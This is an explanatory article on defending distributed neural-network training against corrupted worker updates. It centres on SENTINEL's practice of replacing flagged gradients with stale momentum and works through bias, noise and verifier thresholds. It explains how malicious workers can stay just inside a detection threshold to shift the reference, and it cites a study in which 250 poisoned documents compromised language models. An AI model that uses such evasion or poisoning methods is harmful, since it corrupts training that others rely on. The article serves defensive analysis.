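# Replacing suspect gradients with stale momentum: a defence against poisoned updates and the bias it adds to training

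## Distributed training, momentum and the choices after a gradient is flagged

Gradient replacement is a defence for systems in which many computers train one machine-learning model together and some of them may send corrupted results. When a test marks one computer's contribution as suspect, the system replaces it with a running average of earlier contributions so that training continues without a gap. This average, known as momentum, comes from ordinary optimisation, where it serves a different purpose. The defence matters most when the model's owner cannot vouch for the people who supply the hardware.

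### Gradient descent and its noise

A neural network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss, which measures how badly the network does on given data. The gradient is the vector of slopes: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters a small way against it,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where t counts the steps, gₜ is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

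Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over the whole dataset at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a batch. If the sampling is fair, the estimate equals the exact gradient on average, but almost every individual estimate is off because each batch holds different examples. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) notes that averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of the batch size. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes a batch four times as large.

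This noise makes a corrupted gradient hard to spot, since honest gradients also differ from one another. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, trained small image classifiers under attack and checked whether the honest gradients clustered tightly enough for the convergence guarantee of Krum, a well-known defence, to apply. In 394 of 400 runs, the condition failed at every step. A defence can still work when its guarantee doesn't apply, but the honest workers' gradients varied widely compared with the length of the gradient itself.

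### What the workers send

In the simplest distributed set-up, a central machine called the parameter server sends the current parameters to a group of workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own batch and sends it back, and the server averages the gradients and takes one step. This is data parallelism, in which every worker holds the whole model and processes different data. Many systems replace the server with an "all-reduce", an exchange that gives every worker the same sum or mean. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of a batch that takes four seconds to process and one more to synchronise, so communication takes up a fifth of the training time.

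A model too large for one machine needs pipeline parallelism, in which each worker holds some consecutive layers. *WLB-LLM* (2025) describes how a small batch passes through the workers from first to last and then back. On the way forward, each worker sends the next one its activations, the outputs of its last layer. On the way back, each worker sends the previous one an activation gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the previous worker's outputs. The previous worker uses this vector to compute the gradient for its own parameters.

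```
DATA PARALLELISM: each worker holds the whole model

worker 1, batch 1 -- parameter gradient --\
worker 2, batch 2 -- parameter gradient ---> average -> same update for all
worker 3, batch 3 -- parameter gradient --/

PIPELINE PARALLELISM: each worker holds some of the layers

forward:   worker 1 -- activations --> worker 2 -- activations --> worker 3
backward:  worker 1 <-- act. gradient -- worker 2 <-- act. gradient -- worker 3
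```

Large runs combine the two, with several copies of the pipeline side by side. The two links need different defences. The server receives several estimates of the same parameter gradient, so it can compare them and leave out a corrupted one. An activation gradient belongs to one batch, and the worker waiting for it cannot finish that batch without it. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) builds its defence around this second link, where a stand-in value is most useful.

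### Momentum and its three uses

Momentum in this account is an exponential moving average (EMA) of past gradients:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

The decay rate β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.8 each step keeps 80% of the old average and adds 20% of the new gradient. Here are five steps for a single parameter, starting from m₀ = 0:

| Step | New gradient | 0.8 × old average | 0.2 × new gradient | New average |
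|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.400 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.120 | 1.200 | 2.320 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.856 | 0.800 | 2.656 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.125 | 1.000 | 3.125 |

The gradient varies between 3 and 6 while the average climbs steadily. After five steps the average is only 3.125, although the five gradients have a mean of 4.6, because the average started at zero. The weights on the real gradients add up to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and dividing 3.125 by that gives 4.65. By step 20 the starting zero's weight is down to about 1%. A system that uses the average as a stand-in for a gradient therefore has to wait until that weight is small, or correct for it.

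A gradient's contribution to momentum shrinks at a steady rate. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) measures this by a half-life, the time it takes the contribution to halve. The half-life is about 3.1 steps at β = 0.8 and about 6.6 at β = 0.9, a common setting for language models.

Some authors, including El-Mhamdi and colleagues, define momentum as a plain decayed sum, without the factor (1 − β). For a constant gradient and β = 0.8, that sum settles at five times the gradient. This hardly matters inside an optimiser, because a smaller learning rate compensates for it. As a substitute for a single gradient, however, the sum would be five times too large, so the replacement should use the averaged form, which includes the factor.

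The first use of momentum is smoothing. The optimiser steps along mₜ instead of gₜ, and the errors of successive batches partly cancel. If those errors are independent, the average has (1 − β)/(1 + β) of a single gradient's noise variance, a factor that appears in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026). At β = 0.8 that is one ninth, so the typical error falls to a third. In that paper's bound, however, more momentum does not reduce the total number of gradient evaluations. Smoothing is also not always necessary. Marek and colleagues found that SGD without momentum trained language models competitively at very small batch sizes.

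Momentum can also be used to detect outliers. A checking machine measures how far each new gradient is from the stored average and flags any that are too far away. It has to compare them with mₜ₋₁, the average before the current step, because mₜ would already include part of the suspect gradient. This older average is the stale momentum.

The third use is replacement, where stale momentum takes the flagged gradient's place in the computation. This requires more accuracy than the second use because the replacement moves the parameters, so any error in it goes into the model. A reference only has to be close enough to honest gradients for them to pass the test, and it can lag considerably if the threshold is generous. These uses can be separated. SENTINEL keeps one average for checking and replacing, and leaves smoothing to a separate optimiser.

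### Byzantine workers and poisoned updates

A Byzantine worker may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and covers malfunction as well as malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local data alongside deliberate attack. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers know the defence, see the honest gradients and coordinate what they send. A poisoned update is any corrupted training signal, whether it comes from a Byzantine worker or from bad data.

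Bad data on an honest machine is a narrower threat than a Byzantine worker. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, distinguish a Byzantine worker, which may send an arbitrary vector, from a worker with poisoned data, which follows the algorithm faithfully on corrupted examples. The worker with poisoned data still computes the correct gradient of the loss on those examples, so repeating the calculation on a second machine with the same examples would give the same result and would not reveal the poisoning.

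A narrower attack can still do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A defence that checks only for computers misreporting their work does not protect against this kind of attack.

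Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of loss functions, defences against Byzantine workers reach a training error that is already the best possible against poisoned data. Guarding against the stronger Byzantine threat therefore adds little training error. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines performance on unseen data instead and finds a gap between the two threats. With f misbehaving workers among n, its measure of instability grows like f/(n − f) under poisoning. Under Byzantine failure, it grows at least like √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third of the workers misbehave. For three bad workers in eight, these expressions are 0.6 and 1.2, ignoring constants. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

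The plain average offers no protection against a Byzantine worker. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), whose mean is (2, 2), and a fourth worker tries to make the average of all four (−10, 0). The honest gradients sum to (6, 6), so the attacker multiplies its target by four, subtracts that sum and sends (−46, −6). Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine worker can force any weighted sum of the gradients to any value, provided every worker has a non-zero weight. An attacker who cannot see the other gradients can still move the average arbitrarily far by sending a large enough vector.

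### Five responses to a flagged gradient

Once a test has flagged the fourth worker's vector, the system has to decide what, if anything, stands in its place.

One option is to drop the flagged gradient and average the rest, which recovers (2, 2) in the example. MultiKrum, a standard rule of this kind, scores each gradient by its distance to its nearest neighbours and averages those with the lowest scores. Practitioners had long preferred it to the original Krum, which keeps a single gradient, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds also show that dropping suspects does not restore the honest average exactly. With eight workers, one of them Byzantine, and seven gradients kept, the worst-case squared error is between about 0.7 and 3.0 times the honest gradients' mean squared spread. Dropping a gradient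 also loses the data behind it, and the rule sometimes drops an honest worker's gradient by mistake. Boudou and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the honest workers split into two opposed groups and the attackers place their vectors so that the rule discards one whole group.

The system can instead count the vector as zero. Unlike dropping the vector, this keeps the divisor at four, so the average becomes (1.5, 1.5) and the step is shorter by one worker's share. The 2017 Krum paper contains an early example of such a default. Its model runs in synchronous rounds, and if a Byzantine worker's vector does not arrive, the server treats it as zero. This rule applies to missing vectors, not to those a test has rejected, and is mainly a convenience for the proof. A Byzantine worker could have sent zero anyway, so it gains nothing new by staying silent. Zero is also the one default that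 needs no memory of earlier steps. On a pipeline link, however, a zero activation gradient gives the earlier layers nothing to learn from that batch.

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit and keeps its direction. In their experiments, El-Mhamdi and colleagues set the limit to 2 on one image dataset and 5 on the other. With a limit of 5, the vector (−46, −6) shrinks to about (−4.96, −0.65) and the average is about (0.26, 1.34). One worker among n can shift the sum by at most the limit, and the average by at most the limit divided by n. However, a bounded part of the attack still gets through at every step, and long honest gradients are shortened too. Centered clipping, a later refinement, limits the distance from an old average instead of from zero.

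A trusted machine that has the same data can also recompute the gradient and get the correct vector. This adds computation and delay, and routinely duplicating every worker's task halves throughput, according to Dolatabadi and colleagues. Recomputation may be impossible where workers hold private data, as in training across hospitals or phones.

Replacing a flagged gradient with stale momentum requires no access to the data and no waiting. The divisor used to average the gradients stays the same, the step keeps roughly its usual length, and a worker further back in a pipeline receives a vector it can use. The system has to store one extra vector per checked link, the same size as the gradient it may replace. However, this vector reflects the loss at earlier parameters and contains no information from the batch whose gradient it replaces.

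## A worked example: eight workers, one of them replaced

The harm from an out-of-date substitute depends on how many workers the system replaces and how fast the gradient is changing. A small model puts numbers on both. Eight workers train in data parallel, and at every step the server flags a fraction ρ of them and puts the stale momentum mₜ₋₁ in place of their gradients. The update it applies is

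uₜ = (1 − ρ) ĝₜ + ρ mₜ₋₁

where ĝₜ is the mean of the gradients that passed the test. With one worker in eight replaced, ρ is 1/8 and the update is seven parts fresh gradient to one part old average. The average takes in accepted gradients only:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) ĝₜ

This example uses eight workers and β = 0.8, as in the main experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, who ran eight copies of each group of layers in parallel. SENTINEL replaces activation gradients, but this example replaces parameter gradients because the arithmetic is simpler. The model has a single parameter, so every gradient is one number. The results are calculated, not measured in a real run.

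### How far the stale average trails

Suppose the honest gradient changes by the same amount v at every step and has no noise. At β = 0.8, stale momentum gives a weight of 0.2 to the gradient from one step ago, 0.16 to the one before it, 0.128 to the one before that, and so on. The average age of these gradients is 1/(1 − β), or five steps. Stale momentum therefore trails the current gradient by v/(1 − β) = 5v. Since it makes up a fraction ρ of the update, the update is off by

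lag bias = ρv/(1 − β)

With ρ = 1/8 and β = 0.8, the bias in the update is 0.625v, where v is the amount the gradient falls per step. If the gradient is now 4 and is falling by 0.1 a step, the stale momentum is 4.5. The update is then ⅞ × 4 + ⅛ × 4.5 = 4.0625, about 1.6% too large.

A sudden change has the same total effect. If the gradient jumps by J and then stays constant, the next updates are off by 0.125J, 0.1J, 0.08J and so on as the average catches up, and these errors add up to 0.625J.

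An error of 1.6% does little harm to a single step. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses an optimiser whose steps have a limited length, and in its bound the guaranteed progress falls by twice the error in the update direction. The example therefore loses about 3% of the step's guaranteed progress, ignoring a separate term for the curvature of the loss.

Lag bias also shrinks as the steps shrink, because the gradient changes mainly when the parameters move. Convergence proofs usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. One step moves the parameters by η|uₜ|, so |v| is at most about ηL|uₜ|, and the lag bias is at most about ρηL|uₜ|/(1 − β). Halving the learning rate η halves this bound. If the gradient shrinks by 2% a step, stale momentum is 11% too large and the update is 1.4% too large. At 1% a step, these figures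 are 5.3% and 0.66%. Covering the same ground then takes twice as many steps, but each step misplaces the parameters by a quarter as much, so the total error is half as large.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) rely on the same reasoning in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, where they reuse old momentum for workers absent from a round. They argue that if steps are small, the old momentum stays close to the fresh gradient unless the absence is long.

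Small steps help less when the gradient changes for some other reason. For example, if a run switches from web text to program code, the jump J is the same size at any learning rate. The objective can also change as the parameters change. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) examines a kind of reinforcement learning in which a network learns partly from its own later predictions. Every update changes both the target and the network, so old gradients go out of date for two reasons. The paper treats this staleness as a source of bias that can slow or prevent convergence.

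A longer average has less noise but trails further. Here is the trade-off with one worker in eight replaced:

| Decay rate β | Lag of stale momentum | Error in the update | Noise variance, relative to ĝₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5v | 0.625v | 1/9 |
| 0.9 | 10v | 1.25v | 1/19 |
| 0.99 | 100v | 12.5v | 1/199 |

*Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) finds the same trade-off in ordinary momentum. As β approaches 1, the variance of the average falls, but the paper's bound on the bias from outdated gradients grows without limit.

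Optimisers that step along the average can correct for its lag by computing each new gradient at a point further along the line of travel. *Accelerating LMO-Based Optimization via Implicit Gradient Transport* (2026) gives the distance as β/(1 − β) steps, or four steps at β = 0.8, which is exactly how far the average lags once it includes the newest gradient. This correction does not carry over directly to replacement, because seven eighths of the update consists of fresh gradients, which have no lag. Computing them four steps ahead would introduce an error in the opposite direction.

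### Keeping replacements out of the reference

The model's average learns from accepted gradients only. SENTINEL's pseudocode does the same, but it would be easy to build a system that feeds the applied update uₜ into the average, since uₜ is what the optimiser receives. The average would then absorb its own replacements:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)[(1 − ρ) ĝₜ + ρ mₜ₋₁]

Collecting the terms in mₜ₋₁ gives an ordinary moving average of accepted gradients with a higher decay rate:

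effective decay rate = 1 − (1 − β)(1 − ρ)

At β = 0.8, replacing a quarter of the workers raises the decay rate to 0.85. The average responds more slowly at the moment when the system depends on it more, so the lag bias grows for two reasons at once:

| Share replaced ρ | Effective decay rate | Lag bias, accepted gradients only | Lag bias, replacements absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.825 | 0.625v | 0.71v |
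| 1/4 | 0.85 | 1.25v | 1.67v |
| 1/2 | 0.9 | 2.5v | 5v |

The difference is slight when one worker in eight is replaced, but when half are replaced, absorbing the replacements into the average doubles the error. At ρ = 1 the effective decay rate is 1, so the average stops changing and every step moves the parameters by the same vector, however much the true gradient has changed. Keeping replacements out of the average doesn't help in this case, because there are no accepted gradients to update it with. A system therefore needs a separate rule for steps at which the test flags nearly every worker.

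The same formula arises without any attack. In the setup Otsuka and colleagues consider, each worker takes part in a round with probability p, and its new gradient gets weight α in that worker's average. The expected weight of a new gradient is αp. This equals (1 − β)(1 − ρ) if α is 1 − β and p is 1 − ρ, so missing workers slow an average down in the same way as replaced ones.

### Noise: replacing compared with dropping

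Dropping the flagged gradient leaves no lag at all, so replacement needs some other advantage to justify itself. Lower noise looks like a candidate. Let σ² be the noise variance of a single worker's gradient, with independent errors across workers and steps. If the server drops one worker of eight, the mean of the other seven has variance σ²/7, or 0.143σ². If it replaces that worker instead, the fresh part of the update has a weight of ⅞ and the stale part a weight of ⅛, and their errors are independent:

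variance of uₜ = (σ²/7) × [(⅞)² + (⅛)² × 1/9] ≈ 0.110σ²

This variance is 23% lower than dropping the suspect gradient gives. It is even lower than the 0.125σ² of eight honest workers, which is suspicious because the system has only seven useful gradients.

The saving is temporary because the stale average adds the withheld noise in later steps. Suppose an unlucky batch puts an error of 8 into ĝₜ. With dropping, the whole error enters the update at once. With replacement, 7 enters immediately and the remaining 1 enters through the stale average over later steps, as 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, so the parameters still receive the full error. Over 1,000 steps, the sum of the updates has a noise variance of about 143σ² with either method, against 125σ² for eight honest workers, because both methods lose the eighth worker's data.

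This sum leaves out how the shape of the loss pulls the parameters back after an error. *Reducing the variance in online optimization by transporting past gradients* (2019) includes that pull by analysing quadratic losses, and also finds that momentum's use of past gradients does not lower the variance. An error in one gradient moves the parameters, which affects every later gradient. Raising β over time doesn't remove the problem, because the average then includes many stale gradients from parameters that old errors had already displaced, which amplifies those errors. The variance did fall there when the method also corrected old gradients for the parameters' movement since those gradients were computed.

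For workers with similar data, dropping is at least as good as replacement in the long run and avoids the lag. Replacement's smoother single step may still help if the loss curves so sharply that one bad update could destabilise training. The case for replacement is stronger on pipeline links, where dropping is not an option.

### When the replaced worker has different data

Lag bias fades as training converges, because the gradient stops changing. Replacement can also shift the point that training converges to, and smaller steps do not reduce that shift.

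Suppose seven workers' data pull the single parameter x towards 0, each with loss x²/2 and gradient x. The eighth worker's data pull x towards 8, with loss (x − 8)²/2 and gradient x − 8. The mean of the eight gradients is x − 1, so training ends at x = 1 if all eight workers are honest and none is replaced.

Now suppose the eighth worker is honest but the test flags it at every step. The accepted gradients all equal x, and the shared average becomes an average of past values of x. Both pull towards 0, and training ends there, just as it would if the server dropped the eighth worker. The substitute keeps eight vectors in the sum, but the eighth is computed only from the other seven workers' past gradients.

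The server could instead store a separate gradient for each worker. If it last accepted the eighth worker's gradient when x was 0, the stored gradient is −8. The mean of the seven fresh gradients and the stored one is (7x − 8)/8, which is zero at x = 8/7.

| Treatment of the eighth worker | Where training ends | Average loss of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at every step | 1 | 3.50 |
| Dropped at every step | 0 | 4.00 |
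| Replaced by the shared average | 0 | 4.00 |
| Replaced by its own gradient stored at x = 0 | 8/7 | 3.51 |

Training slightly overshoots the joint optimum of x = 1 because the stored gradient is out of date. At x = 1 the eighth worker's true gradient would be −7, but the server still uses −8. More generally, with a gradient stored at x₀, training settles at (8 − x₀)/7, which misses the joint optimum by one seventh of the distance between x₀ and 1. Accepting an occasional fresh gradient corrects most of this error. If the server accepts one after training has settled at 8/7, training moves to 48/49, about 0.98, and accepting another there moves it to about 1.003.

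The comparison changes a little if the test flags the eighth worker only some of the time. If it flags that worker at random in half of all steps, training ends at 0.5 on average when flagged gradients are dropped, and at about 0.53 when they are replaced with the shared average. The shared average does better because it still includes some of the worker's earlier gradients. In practice the flags would hardly be random, since the same unusual data that make the worker useful also make it look suspicious.

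Storing the vectors separately means keeping eight in memory instead of one. Otsuka and colleagues accept this partly because, as in this example, their server still has an estimate from every honest worker, including those that did not take part in the round. However, a stored vector is no more trustworthy than the worker that sent it.

### An attacker that avoids the flag

An attacker that the test flags at every step has no direct influence, because its vector appears in neither ĝₜ nor mₜ₋₁. The attacker can still deprive the system of one worker's data and add the lag bias of 0.625v, but it cannot choose the direction of that bias.

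It does better by staying just inside the threshold. Suppose that the test flags any gradient further than τ from the reference mₜ₋₁, that the honest gradients average 0, and that a fraction γ of the workers are malicious. The attackers know the reference and send mₜ₋₁ + τ at every step. All of them pass, so the mean of the accepted gradients is γ(mₜ₋₁ + τ), and the reference moves towards it. The reference stops moving when it equals that mean:

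m = γ(m + τ), which gives m = γτ/(1 − γ)

The limit is the threshold multiplied by the ratio of malicious to honest workers. These are the values for eight workers at β = 0.8:

| Malicious workers | Fraction γ | Final displacement | Steps to cover 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | τ/7, or 0.14τ | 12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | τ/3, or 0.33τ | 15 |
| 4 | 1/2 | τ | 22 |

With four malicious workers, the reference ends at a distance τ from the honest average, which puts the honest workers at the threshold. If the reference moved any further, the test would reject them and accept the attackers. Noise makes the test reject some honest workers sooner, because gradients on the far side of the honest average from the reference reach the threshold first. More generally, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) state in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that once more than half of the workers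 are malicious, the error of any rule for combining their vectors can be unbounded.

The final displacement does not depend on the decay rate β, so a longer average only delays it. With one attacker and β = 0.99, covering 90% of the distance takes about 260 steps instead of 12, which is still short in a run of many thousands. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a matching bound for SENTINEL's reference. Their bound, which also does not contain β, is γε, where ε is the maximum distance between an attacker's vector and the honest one. In this example that distance is τ/(1 − γ), because the attacker gains from the displacement it has already caused, so the two results agree.

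Holding the honest average at 0 is artificial, because the attack moves the parameters, which changes the honest gradients. If the parameters are free to move, training stops when the accepted gradients sum to 0. The reference is then back at 0, but the honest gradients average −γτ/(1 − γ), which has size τ/7 for one attacker in eight.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) made the same calculation before it was used in distributed training. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies a detector that learns a running average of normal web traffic and flags requests too far from it. The attacker supplies a fixed fraction γ of the traffic and always places its requests on the edge of the accepted region. If the detector accepts every honest request, the expected displacement, measured in units of the threshold, approaches γ/(1 − γ). The paper then lets the detector reject a few honest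 requests, but switches off learning if false alarms exceed a set rate. This limit protects honest users and also limits the attack. For γ = 1/8 and a 1% limit on false alarms, the bound on displacement rises from 0.143 to 0.154.

The result depends on honest data pulling the reference back. Kloft and Laskov also examine an attacker that supplies all the data, and there the displacement grows steadily without limit. The same applies when a server tests each worker only against that worker's own history. At β = 0.8, a malicious worker can move its private reference by 0.2τ a step, or 10τ in 50 steps. Its next vector can then be 11τ from the honest value and shift the average of eight by about 1.4τ, ten times the limit under a shared reference. If the test later flags the worker, the server may use the poisoned history as the replacement. A server can avoid this and still keep a separate replacement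 for each worker if it tests them all against the shared reference.

An average that gives equal weight to all past data is much harder to displace. By Kloft and Laskov's logarithmic bound, an attacker needs about 110,000 malicious points to move an average that starts from five honest points by 10τ. But such an average can hardly follow honest change either, and gradients change throughout training.

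The threshold τ can't be very small. When the honest gradient changes by v each step, honest workers are already 5|v| from the reference before any noise, so τ must exceed 5|v| for the test to accept them. That allows one attacker in eight a displacement of at least 5|v|/7, or about 0.71|v|. Lag therefore reduces accuracy both through the replacement itself and through the looser test it requires.

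### Why averaging over time does not remove a steady push

A long average shrinks independent noise, but not a small attack that pushes every gradient in the same direction. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* writes an honest worker's momentum as a weighted sum of its past gradients, with weights that add up to one. If every gradient contains the same extra amount c, the average therefore also contains c, whatever the decay rate β. Independent noise shrinks to a third of its typical size at β = 0.8 and to about a fourteenth at β = 0.99.

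A push too small to notice in any one round can therefore still do harm over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such pushes defeat every method that combines the workers' vectors without tracking who sent what in earlier rounds. Even on simple bowl-shaped losses, these methods can be left with a permanent error whose size grows with the fraction of attackers and the noise variance.

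Their defence has each worker average its own gradients before sending them, which brings honest vectors closer together and makes a constant push easier to detect. Suppose the noise in a single gradient has a standard deviation of 1, and the server sets its threshold at three standard deviations to avoid rejecting honest workers. With one attacker in eight, testing single gradients allows a final displacement of 3/7, or 0.43. Testing worker averages at β = 0.8 lowers the threshold to 1 and the displacement to 0.14. At β = 0.99 the displacement falls to about 0.03. In experiments with 25 workers on a set of small images, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum generally improved all five combining rules they tried, and that larger momentum made training more stable.

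This protection has a drawback, because the workers' averages also trail the gradient. The paper's convergence theorem limits this lag by setting 1 − β to 8ηL, which permits a long average only when the learning rate is small. By the smoothness limit, |v| is at most about ηL|uₜ|, so the stale average trails by no more than about an eighth of the update's length. The defence also requires the same workers to remain malicious throughout the run. If different workers could turn malicious in each round, a steady push would no longer show up in any one worker's history, and the paper's lower bound would apply to every algorithm, including those with memory.

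## How SENTINEL replaces a flagged gradient

SENTINEL works on pipeline links, where the system cannot simply drop a suspect vector. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 128 workers arranged as 16 stages with eight copies of each stage. Each batch follows a path through 16 workers, one per stage. There are eight paths, and each processes its own batches.

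### Verifiers between the stages

Between each pair of neighbouring stages sits a verifier, a machine that the model's owner controls. Workers on a path communicate only through these verifiers. A verifier checks every activation going forward and every activation gradient coming back, then sends a tensor on to the next stage. The check is light enough to run without a graphics card. For a model with four billion parameters, Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a worker rents for about $1.21 an hour and a verifier for about $0.15.

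The owner must also trust the first and last stages, which handle the training text and compute the loss. In each of the remaining stages, more than half of the workers must be honest. SENTINEL does not check the separate exchange in which the eight copies of a stage average their parameter gradients, so this exchange needs its own defence, such as Krum.

Training starts with a warm-up of 1,000 steps in which only honest workers take part. During the warm-up, the verifiers build two averages for each stage, one of activations with β = 0.9 and one of activation gradients with β = 0.8. All eight copies of a stage share these averages. Although the system is meant for strangers' computers, the owner can run the warm-up on a small number of their own machines before admitting anyone else. In the paper's example, the owner of a 40-layer model starts with 40 machines, one per layer, and then admits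 280 volunteers. The owner's machines then make up an eighth of the total.

### Four distances and a moving threshold

After the warm-up, the verifier compares each new vector with the stale average in four ways. The mean absolute difference measures how far apart the entries are. The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both vectors to the same mean and spread, then averages the squared differences. The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose sign differs between the two vectors. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares how the values are distributed along random directions, instead of entry by entry.

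The verifier needs several measures because each misses some attacks. Suppose the average is (2, −1, 1, −2):

| Vector sent | Mean absolute difference | Normalised Euclidean | Sign flip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: (4, −2, 2, −4) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed: (−2, 1, −1, 2) | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The rescaling hides the doubling completely, and the signs do not change. The verifier flags a vector if any of the four measures is out of range.

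For each measure, the verifier sets the accepted range using the distances of vectors it accepted in the last 100 steps, which is up to 800 values per stage. It finds their median and interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), then flags any distance that differs from the median by at least k times that gap. For example, with a median of 1.0, quartiles of 0.9 and 1.1, and the conventional k of 1.5, it accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3.

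If honest distances followed a normal distribution, k = 1.5 would flag about 4% of them on each measure. The verifier therefore raises k until the share of past distances outside the range falls to a target such as 1%, which requires a k of about 1.9 for a normal distribution. It lowers k if the share falls far below the target. An optional last step keeps each limit a minimum distance from the median, set as a fraction of the median, so that the test does not become too strict when distances vary very little.

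The range also has a lower limit. If a worker skips the computation and sends an average of old vectors, that average may be suspiciously close to the reference, and the verifier can flag it.

### One flagged vector on its way through the pipeline

Suppose the worker at stage 12 of one path sends a corrupted activation gradient. The verifier flags it, records a violation and sends stage 11 the stale average for that link. Stage 11 computes its own activation gradient from this substitute, but the next verifier discards the result and sends stage 10 the stale average for the next link. This continues down to stage 1, so one corrupted gradient leaves 11 workers without a fresh gradient, although they may all be honest.

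Losing one gradient affects every earlier stage because of the chain rule. The gradient for stage 5 is a product of terms from every later stage, including stage 12, and nobody can compute it correctly without the missing term. The number of affected stages depends on the attacker's position, so a flagged gradient from stage 2 affects only stage 1, while one from stage 15 affects 14 stages. At each affected stage, the other seven paths still deliver fresh gradients, so one eighth of the gradients are replaced, as in the worked example.

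SENTINEL has no replacement step for activations, so the verifier after stage 12 flags a corrupted activation but still forwards it unchanged. Stages 13 to 16 process the corrupted batch as usual, and their verifiers do not attribute the odd results to those stages. The repair begins only in the backward pass, when the verifiers replace gradients.

The paper is inconsistent about which workers then receive stale momentum. According to its explanation, every worker on the path does, but its pseudocode replaces only the gradients sent by stage 12 and earlier stages.

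| What the verifier flags at stage 12 | What stages 1–11 receive | What stages 12–15 receive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Stale momentum | Real gradient |
| Activation, in the explanation | Stale momentum | Stale momentum |
| Activation, in the pseudocode | Stale momentum | Gradient computed from the corrupted batch |

Under the pseudocode, stages 13 to 15 train on the corrupted batch unless their own gradients also fail the test. Under the explanation, the repair is still incomplete, because stage 13 computes its parameter gradient from both the activation it received and the incoming gradient, and SENTINEL replaces only the incoming gradient. The last stage computes the loss itself and receives no activation gradient, so the replacement rule cannot protect its update. Averaging over the eight paths limits this damage but does not remove it.

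Throughout, the workers keep processing batches at the same pace and receive vectors of the usual shape. Dolatabadi and colleagues intend this to keep an attacker from learning that a verifier has caught it.

The verifiers leave flagged vectors out of the averages and divide by the number of clean workers. Otherwise a single attacker could corrupt the average used both to test gradients and to replace flagged ones. If one worker of eight sent a gradient with entries of 1,000, the average would move by 0.2 × 1,000/8 = 25 in every entry. Honest gradients would then be far from the average at the next step, so the verifier would flag them and replace them with the attacker's contribution. The pseudocode has another gap here. After an activation is flagged at stage 12, the pseudocode excludes the path from the activation average only at that stage, but in the explanation, later stages exclude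 it too.

### Five violations and a hundred clean steps

Each verifier counts a worker's flagged vectors as violations and bans the worker when the count reaches five. It bans a worker immediately if a deviation is more than 100 times the threshold. The count falls by one after 100 consecutive clean steps, so an honest worker with an occasional unusual batch can recover.

These numbers limit how often a worker can trigger replacement and still stay in the run. The limit depends on how one reads the forgiveness rule. On the most natural reading, each forgiven violation requires its own 100 clean steps. A worker can then commit four violations straight away and one more after every 100 clean steps, a rate of just under 1%. In the 4,000 steps after the warm-up in a typical experiment, it can trigger replacement at most 43 times.

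The pseudocode can also be read more leniently, with the count falling by one at the worker's 100th clean step in a row and at every clean step after that. Four violations then take 103 clean steps to clear, and the limit rises to four violations in every 107 steps, or 3.7%.

Several attackers can combine their allowances, and the first stage is affected most because every later stage can contaminate its gradients. In the main experiments, two of the eight workers in a stage are malicious. If that holds in all 14 untrusted stages, there are 28 attackers. If each triggers one replacement every 101 steps and the replacements never overlap, about 3.5% of the gradients that reach the first stage are stale. This is well below the one eighth in the worked example, so the average lag bias is smaller in proportion.

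An attacker also has to know its own count to use its full allowance, and the concealment makes that difficult. But the limit does not apply to an attacker that stays just inside the threshold, like the one in the worked example.

### When most of a stage looks wrong

The worked example showed that the average stops updating if the test flags every worker. To prevent this, SENTINEL applies a different rule when a verifier flags more than half of the unbanned workers in a stage at the same step. It treats the workers as honest and attributes the flags to a change in the data or the model. The verifier then clears the flags, passes on the real vectors and updates the average with all of them. In a stage of eight workers, this takes five flags, or four after two bans.

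The justification is that attackers, assumed to be a minority in every stage, cannot produce so many flags alone. If they are not a minority, the verifier cannot distinguish an attack from an honest change anyway.

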